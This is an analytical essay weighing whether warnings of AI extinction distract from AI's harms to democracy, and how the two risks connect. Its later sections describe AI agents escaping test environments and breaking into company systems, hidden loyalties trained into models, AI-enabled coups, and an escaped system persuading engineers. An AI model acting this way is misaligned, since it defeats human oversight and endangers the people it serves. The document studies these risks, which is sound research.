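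During the alarm of September 2026, critics again argued that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by a departing OpenAI researcher in 2024. In The Intercept, Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thought that constant attention to the end of the world had made the real risks worse. Ball (2026) made a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

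These critics differ over which harm is being neglected, and few concentrate on elections. Biddle (2026) complained in the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one between two nuclear powers. His example is itself a possible catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about whether talk of extinction draws attention from harms to democracy.

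The hypothesis also combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about talk of extinction | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It lowers public concern | People who hear it rate present harms as less serious than similar people who do not |
| It takes news space | Editors run fewer stories about present harms when they run more about extinction |
| It takes money and staff | Funders and researchers drop work on present harms to take up existential risk |
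| It weakens law | Legislators delay or water down rules on present harms because of it |

### Three experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses and methods on record in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

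They took real news headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. One group of participants read five headlines about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms and another read five about benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways:

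- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the problem is to occur within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the problem would be if it did occur.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised it might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment. In the third, they used all three questions.

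The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed participants' ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, they could expect three or four to pass that test by chance. The adjustment raises each p-value to allow for this.

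| Rating | Study 1 (February 2024; 3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (May 2024; 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (June 2024; 4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Immediate harms: capability, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harms: likelihood, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harms: impact, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

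People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of their ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, and the rise was clear in Study 1. If people had only a fixed amount of concern, those ratings should have fallen. They may have risen because a frightening story about AI makes people warier of AI in general.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a drop, since a biased hiring tool may seem minor next to extinction. But the same participants tended to rate immediate harms as more likely, and the drop in impact did not recur in Study 3. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4,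 which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2.

Study 3, however, had no British participants, so it could not show whether the drop came mainly from them. The simple average of the two results is still a fall of about 0.15 points. The experiments give good grounds for rejecting a large, general distraction effect on individuals, but they cannot rule out a very small one.

In Study 3, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. People rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. The immediate harms in these experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, and Hoes and Gilardi report no separate result for elections.

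The design leaves out much of what the critics fear. Each participant read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public heard about extinction for weeks in the autumn of 2026, more than two years after the experiments. A change in an ordinary reader's opinion also does not show what an editor, a funder or a legislator would do. Rating scales let people call both dangers serious, but a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. The concerns raised by *Nature* and by Hanna and Bender were mainly about regulation, so these results do not refute them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

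### Polls after the autumn alarm

Polls from late 2026 come closer to testing long exposure, though they have no control group. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after weeks of news about runaway AI, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The question does not isolate harm to democracy, since faked election content and an AI-designed virus both count as misuse by people.

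The same poll allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. If the alarm had made people forget everyday harms, that share should have dropped, though concern about one kind of harm may have fallen while concern about another rose.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Researchers could use this difference to test whether concern about extinction displaces other concerns. If it does, liberals' worries about deepfakes should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same years.

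The wording of surveys about AI affects their results, but Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

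### What moves people to act

People can be concerned about something without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between concerns.

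Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. The others were inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. The last explanation may also apply to some democratic harms, because few voters can point to a fake that changed their own vote.

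If extinction motivates people to act less than the other subjects do, it is unlikely to draw many of them away from campaigns about jobs or children. But none of the messages was about elections or misinformation, so the study does not show whether existential risk or harm to democracy motivates people more. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in the study suggests that concern about harm to democracy is widespread: 77% of Americans worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos, compared with 71% who worried about permanent job losses.

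Trippenbach and colleagues have their own stake in the result. Several work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, and they accept that the risk of extinction is serious. They propose talking about jobs and children because they think it will build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. The test was also a year old when Coxon's post appeared. A hundred million views show that talk of extinction can now hold the public's attention, but they don't show that it leads people to act.

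### News space

Talk of extinction has taken up a fairly small share of news coverage of AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined this coverage in 27 countries and found that risks to society, especially economic and political ones, received the most attention. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation featured in 21.6% of articles on AI risk in left-leaning US outlets and 20.8% in right-leaning ones. Some of those articles discussed the effects of misinformation on democracy.

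These findings make it hard to argue that talk of extinction had pushed other harms out of the news by 2025. They do not rule out some displacement, because they do not show what editors would have published without it. Coverage of AI also grew about tenfold after ChatGPT's release, so a smaller share for present harms would not by itself mean that readers heard less about them. For example, if newspapers published 100 articles about AI risks, 20 of them about misinformation, and the total then grew tenfold while misinformation's share fell to 15%, the number of articles about misinformation would rise from 20 to 150.

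Talk of extinction also comes and goes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed in March that the public had largely dropped the subject since 2023. By September it was widespread again. To test whether such talk distracts from democratic harms, researchers could compare coverage of chatbot errors and fake videos before and after Coxon's resignation, but American newspapers would have covered those subjects more in September anyway because an election was coming. Countries that received the same news but had no election that autumn would give a cleaner comparison.

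### Money and staff

The claim about money has the most visible support. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people and society, thinks that organisations concerned with existential risk receive far too large a share of funding. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. It also describes how money can buy influence over policy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

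Grants for work on present harms were much smaller, but they grew after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna and Gebru worked, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

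Both sets of figures can be right, because money for AI safety may be far more plentiful, as Müller and Spielkamp argue, without having come at the expense of other work. Showing displacement would require finding funders who cut grants for work on present harms, or who would have made such grants if nobody had talked about extinction. The Ford Foundation's grants make an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but they are weak evidence about later years, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant. They are also weak evidence about funding for work on elections, which is neither organisation's main focus.

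Less is known about whether work on extinction draws staff away from work on democratic harms. It does when a researcher switches from studying deepfakes to studying runaway AI, but not when a student chooses AI safety over a career in finance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Disinformation and influence were chosen by 22.1%, while the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems were each chosen by 21.6%. Experts clearly still worry about more than existential risk, though the survey did not measure how they spend their working hours.

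### Attention from governments

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is probably the best example of existential risk taking up room on a political agenda. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with topics related to existential risk, while the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers said that they did not mean to play down misinformation or bias, but thought that existing international processes and national governments could handle those better. Whether this was a reasonable division of labour or a form of neglect depends on whether those processes and governments deal with these problems.

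*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented social and political harms less visible. That alone would not show that the agendas lead to weaker laws. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps in between, asking whether politicians focus on future developments, whether talk of existential risk caused that focus, and whether the focus reduces their work on present harms. It finds the case for distraction largely unsupported, partly because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content while also weighing proposals about future risks.

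That example shows that politicians can deal with both, but not that they gave democratic harms as much effort as they would have if people had never discussed extinction, because nobody can observe the laws California would have passed in that case. Drafts, hearing schedules and interviews with legislators' staff could provide better evidence, for instance if they showed that a committee had dropped a bill on election deepfakes to make time for one on advanced models. Without such a case, the claim that talk of extinction weakens laws on democratic harms is plausible but unproven.

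### The reverse charge and a middle position

If attention is scarce, concern about present harms could also crowd out concern about catastrophic ones. People who worry about extinction can point to the years after 2023, when the public got used to AI at work and school and stopped discussing whether it might end the world. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

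This is no stronger evidence of displacement than the figures on the other side. Interest in extinction may have faded because nothing happened for a while, and it came back quickly once AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. Stories about suicides may even have helped by making people more interested in regulating AI in general. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read only about immediate harms. A similar experiment could directly test whether talk of immediate harms distracts from extinction, but their analysis concentrated on the effects of the existential-risk headlines.

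Both charges also depend on a judgement about the dangers, because attention to a subject is a distraction only if the subject deserves less of it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion will think almost any hearing on it is a waste of time, while someone who puts it at 10% will think the same of most hearings on other subjects. Better data on news coverage and grants would not settle that disagreement.

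Some people reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. In their 2023 article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent threats of extinction. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch say they take long-term risks seriously, but object to treating AGI as inevitable or as the main question. They think work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other in theory. In practice, they argue, cooperation fails when one side multiplies a small probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because no present harm can outweigh the result.

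The objection is weak against people who count only those alive today, because their view doesn't settle in advance whether a damaged election or a risk of catastrophe matters more.

AlgorithmWatch examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation before regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards often failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. Finding such gaps requires people who know the local candidates and have time to test the chatbots. A fall in public interest in extinction would not by itself provide such people.

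## Where the two risks connect

AI's harms to democracy and existential risk from AI are different problems, but either could make the other worse. A society that cannot agree on basic facts may handle a dangerous technology badly, and a dictatorship that nobody could remove would fall under both concerns. Researchers have proposed several links between the two. The early steps of each link have some support from history or from AI in use today, but the claim that the damage would be permanent has much less.

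### Damaged public debate as a risk factor

A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive, but the war could push governments to build or use weapons that threaten everyone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI could also be a risk factor, even if nobody ever builds AGI.

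Their account of public debate begins with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies design them to hold users' attention, which posts that make people angry do well. Users become more hostile to their opponents and less well informed. Politicians then refuse to compromise, legislatures fail to pass laws on urgent problems, and people stop trusting the institutions that would have to lead them through a disaster.

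The clearest example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments needed people to wear masks, stay at home and get vaccinated while conspiracy theories about vaccines spread on social media. A deadlier virus would require even more cooperation. The path from damaged debate to runaway AI is less direct. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect an arms race to make developers careless about safety, and damaged debate matters mainly because it could leave a legislature too deadlocked to restrain them.

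Even the early steps are uncertain. Later research has cast doubt on the idea that algorithms keep people from seeing opposing views, though Summerfield and colleagues think algorithms may still increase hostility by promoting divisive posts. AI can also improve debate. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, an AI system suggested less adversarial wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved when they did. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out most such benefits, so their account cannot show whether AI makes debate worse overall.

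The larger gap is the size of the effect, which depends on two quantities:

added risk = rise in the chance that debate breaks down × (risk of catastrophe after a breakdown − risk without one)

Suppose AI raises the chance of a breakdown by 10 percentage points, and a breakdown raises the risk of existential catastrophe from 1% to 1.2%. The added risk is 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 1.6 million lives, which would justify a good deal of effort. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no estimates, and they call any comparison of sizes based on their diagram of causes "speculative at best". They tentatively suggest that rivalry between states deserves particular attention, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider.

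Polarisation blocks action on some subjects more than others. In 2026 many Republican and Democratic voters were anxious about AI, although they disagreed about most other things.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a single overwhelming event. Ord, for example, described an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken the economy, politics and public trust over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

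Her illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public discussion nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided and distrustful to restore order together. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

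Harm to democracy makes this collapse harder to stop, although it does not start the collapse. In a society with trusted news and a trusted government, the same blackout might cause a month of severe hardship rather than a collapse.

Kasirzadeh's evidence that failures spread comes from other connected systems, such as electricity grids, which one failed power station can bring down, and financial markets, where a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses. Nobody has shown that AI's separate harms are already adding up in this way. She responds to the objection that such a process is too complex to predict by calling for simulations and monitoring of warning signs, but she does not say how much damage would bring society to the point of collapse. Until someone specifies that threshold, ten years without a collapse could mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that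 the damage is still building up.

The hardest part to explain is why people would never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that people have rebuilt after earlier civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to the rest. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not how it could become permanent. The world survived the pandemic, so her example supports the objection at least as well as it supports her reply.

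Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries. But when she describes citizens resisting surveillance, their resistance leads to more surveillance, and nobody in her 2040 scenario succeeds in repairing anything.

### Institutions that no longer need people

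Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence that requires neither a sudden collapse nor an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People influence institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
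2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work. Companies and governments that keep using people fall behind those that switch.
3. Institutions lose their practical reasons to look after people, and voting alone is too weak to replace those reasons.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion.
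5. In the end people cannot command resources or change what happens to them, and may struggle even to get food and shelter.

The historical case for the early steps is fairly strong. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government that treats its population too badly also risks having its police and soldiers refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with today's "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxing them.

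Elections might continue throughout, and politicians would still campaign, but they would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and run public services in ways too complex for voters to follow. Votes would have less and less effect. Damage to democracy is therefore part of how this catastrophe happens, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario it mainly makes repairs harder.

Some obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the companies that own it and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem this way requires more trust in a government that has less reason to earn it. They also recommend limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps,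 because a country that adopts them gives up some economic benefits to its rivals.

The oil comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kulveit and colleagues draw. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so revenue that doesn't come from citizens does not by itself destroy accountability. They could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, offices and hospitals, and that no state has ever been able to do without people. This is a fair reply, but it means there is no precedent for the most important part of their argument.

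They call the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible", mainly because AI-run police and surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. Jedlička doubts that people would wait that long to resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

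Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will stop needing workers. If they are right, resistance has a good chance of succeeding while human work still matters and a poor chance afterwards. People would lose their influence permanently only if they acted too late in nearly every powerful country. That could happen if each government feared falling behind the others, but predicting it is a much stronger claim than predicting that AI will weaken workers and voters.

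### A small group that seizes power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider a faster route, in which a head of government, a military commander or the leaders of an AI company use AI to take over a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the help of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do their work instead.

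The researchers describe three ways a small group could gain this advantage. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone. Somebody with access to a model's training could give the model a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after an army or government department adopted it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

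The harm to democracy would be immediate. Whether it was also existential would depend on what happened afterwards. Past dictatorships have ended when the army deserted the ruler, or when the ruler died without a successor strong enough to hold on to power. A ruler with an AI-run army would have less to fear from desertion, and the AI systems could keep enforcing the same orders under a successor.

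But a regime in one country, however secure, leaves the rest of humanity free to oppose it. To count as an existential catastrophe, it would have to control the world or get so far ahead that no other country could ever challenge it. The argument therefore depends heavily on one group gaining a very large lead in AI and keeping it. If several countries or companies stay close behind, a coup could still be a disaster for the people living under it, but outsiders would have the means to contain it.

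No one has carried out a coup like this, so the evidence covers only its parts. In the incidents of 2026, AI companies could not reliably keep their own agents within limits, which suggests that a group relying on such agents to seize a country might not control them either. The group would have to give the agents weapons and access to vital systems, with few people left to check what they did. A coup by humans could therefore end in loss of control to AI.

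Several precautions would help against both outcomes. Outside auditors could check AI systems for hidden loyalties, companies could stop any one person from having sole use of their most capable systems, and armies could require their AI systems to refuse illegal orders. These measures would protect elections and also reduce existential risk, whereas labels on campaign advertisements help only with elections.

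### Persuasion and AI swarms

An AI system that had escaped control might use persuasion to get help from people. Surveys of voters are a poor guide to this danger because they measure average changes of a few points across thousands of people, while an escaped system might need to convince only one engineer with the right password. But there is little direct evidence that systems would depend on persuasion, and the agents that left their test environments in 2026 did not have to persuade anyone to let them out.

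People could also use AI persuasion to weaken the institutions that would have to respond to a crisis. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts work towards a shared goal, write in different styles and adjust to how people respond. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Bostrom is one of the paper's 22 authors.

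A swarm's main advantage would be making one operator look like a crowd. People judge what to believe partly by what others seem to believe, and agreement among strangers is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. Thousands of accounts posing as unrelated citizens could create a false consensus. They could also spread doubt about election officials, courts and official statistics until enough people accepted "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting its result.

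The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines how this might look in a European country in 2029. AI drafts a proposal for mass deportations, organises the signatures needed for a referendum, and fills online forums with supportive posts from invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow. Altman had argued in earlier work that such referendums can act as a safety valve for public anger, but in this scenario AI's involvement makes the referendum a cause of unrest.

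During a Russian influence operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of human labour limited such operations, and that AI could remove those limits. AI may make posts cheaper and faster to produce, but it is less clear that the posts would reach the other 99% of users unless the accounts could gain acceptance in communities that had no interest in the earlier propaganda.

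One propaganda tactic does not need human readers. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. Chatbots could then repeat the articles' claims to users who have never seen the sites.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and say that people may respond by moving to smaller online groups or relying more on professional journalism. They describe a plausible way for fake accounts to lead to a postponed election. But a postponed election falls far short of a regime that nobody can ever remove, and a swarm of fake accounts has no obvious means of keeping power. It would be more dangerous if used by a group already trying to seize power by other means.

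### Fear of extinction as a danger to democracy

Concern about existential risk can also harm democracy. A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone, or who finds it useful to say so, can defend almost any restriction as minor compared with that danger. Governments could keep research secret, rule by emergency decree or allow only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI. Kasirzadeh herself says that decisive risks call for centralised controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and coordinated emergency responses. Those controls might be sensible, but they would give a few officials great power over a technology that most people use.

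In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) argue more broadly that AI policy focused on legal compliance and preventing existential risk treats political choices as technical problems for experts, and so lacks democratic legitimacy. For high-risk uses of AI, they want citizens' groups and affected communities to share in formal decisions and be able to veto them. They concede that it is unclear who could legitimately speak for those communities.

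Fear could also do damage even if no government exploits it. Jedlička compares the expectation of powerful AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their country may organise against it, and people who depend on the industry may organise to defend it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that this anticipation causes, whether or not the technology ever arrives.

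People who worry about existential risk can answer that they also have reason to fear concentrated power, since a permanent dictatorship is one of the outcomes they want to prevent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work is an example of this concern. Safeguards can also limit emergency controls. A law can expire unless parliament renews it, courts can review how officials use it, and inspectors can publish their conclusions about a company while keeping dangerous technical details secret. Kasirzadeh would combine central oversight of the most advanced systems with a network of separate bodies that watch for harm in particular sectors. Schroeder and colleagues worry that politicians could use rules against swarms to punish platforms they dislike. They want monitors to look for coordinated fake accounts, which would mean no official has to decide which opinions are true.

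These safeguards are a good answer to the claim that precaution must be undemocratic, but a weaker one to the claim that it often will be, because a government in a hurry may leave them out and secrecy makes it hard for voters to notice. So far, the danger the critics describe is plausible but not well documented. When warnings of extinction dominated the news in September 2026, the American president called them a hoax and did not use them to claim emergency powers, though a government that took the warnings seriously would be a better test of the critics' claim.

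### A test for a real link

One objection to all these connections is that they stretch the word "existential" to cover any serious harm. Bad schools, recessions and corruption also make societies worse at handling danger. A loose enough standard would make each of them an existential risk, and the word would no longer help people decide what to do first. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention scholars who go further and treat damage to public information as existential in its own right, because truth might cease to mean anything.

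The objection is right about careless uses of the word, and researchers already have other terms. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 documents and sorted the large-scale risks they found into 13 categories, without judging how plausible any of them is. Loss of control, damage to democracy, damage to information, concentration of power and irreversible social change are separate categories. A risk can be "systemic", meaning it affects a whole society, without being permanent.

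But the objection does not defeat every link. Bostrom's definition has included permanent repression from the beginning, so a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove fits it without any stretching. A claimed link between democratic harm and existential risk should meet two conditions:

- **A stated causal path.** Each step says who does what and why the next step follows, so that researchers can look for evidence of it.
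- **A permanent outcome.** The argument explains why people could not undo the result later, in any country.

If a harm could lead to a permanent outcome only by making some other danger worse, it is a risk factor.

| Proposed link | Is there a causal path? | Why would the outcome be permanent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged public debate | Yes, but nobody knows the size of the effect | Only through another danger, such as a pandemic or runaway AI | Risk factor |
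| Accumulating harms | Yes, as a scenario | Kasirzadeh explains why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody would recover | Incomplete |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, in detail | Institutions no longer need people, and AI-run security forces prevent revolt | Meets both conditions if those predictions hold worldwide |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Yes | The rulers need no human helpers, and no other country can challenge them | Meets both conditions if one group gains and keeps a huge lead |
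| Persuasion by an uncontrolled system | In part | Only if the system can also keep its power by other means | One tool within the argument about loss of control |
| AI swarms | Yes, as far as emergency rule | No explanation so far | Democratic harm, and possibly a risk factor |
| Fear of extinction | Yes | Only if emergency controls lead to a lasting seizure of power | Possible risk factor |

The test only separates claims about existential risk from claims about other serious harms, so a link can meet both conditions and still be unlikely. The test also sometimes gives a different order of importance from the news. The fake video that accused James Talarico of misconduct reached hundreds of thousands of people during an election, but nobody has described how it could lead to a permanent loss of humanity's future. A law that let one official command an AI-run police force without court review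 might attract far less attention, but it would be a step along a path that could end in such a loss.

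## How reports, laws and company rules classify the two

Laws and company rules have to categorize each danger, even when public debate does not. Most treat loss of control as a problem for the few companies that build the most advanced models, and harm to elections mainly as a problem of how people use AI and whether they label AI-generated content. The European Union (EU) is a partial exception, because it also expects those few companies to assess whether their models could manipulate the public.

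### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three groups by how they arise. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. In a malfunction, the system fails. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI.

Influence and manipulation come under malicious use, beside cyberattacks and biological weapons, while loss of control comes under malfunctions. These categories fit the typical case of each concern but divide up the harms to democracy. A foreign state's fake video is malicious use, a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date counts as a malfunction because it is unreliable, and a slow weakening of citizens' judgement would be a systemic risk. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. No chapter covers elections as a whole, so a reader has to gather the evidence from three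 places.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People regained control, so the judgement may still be right, but it is less reassuring now.

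Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is harder for loss of control, because a government that is slow to deal with election fakes can usually improve its response before the next election.

The 2026 edition also narrows its scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. It still covers manipulation because better models could make it worse. Crude fakes and inaccurate chatbot answers fit this scope less well, since they don't require an advanced model.

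### Four parts of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals with these dangers in four places. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some of the Act's duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned manipulation | Subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | In force since February 2025 |
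| High-risk uses | Systems intended to influence an election or how people vote | Mainly the developer, with some duties for the organisation using it | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Labelling | AI-made images, audio, video and some text | Developers mark the output; organisations that publish deepfakes disclose them | In force |
| Systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | In force since August 2025, with full EU enforcement since August 2026 |

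The ban is narrower than it sounds, because a regulator must show a manipulative technique, a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. A chatbot that openly persuades a voter with accurate facts meets none of these conditions. Hidden instructions like those in the eight-week experiment come closer, but they changed opinions so little that a regulator would struggle to show that any particular person made a different decision, let alone suffered significant harm.

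The high-risk category applies to a system because of its purpose and does not require proof of harm. A party's canvassing chatbot would qualify, but software that only plans a campaign's logistics would not. The chatbot's developer would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A general-purpose chatbot that voters happen to consult is harder to classify, because its developer did not intend it to influence votes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting date for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. France's presidential election, due in spring 2027, will take place before then.

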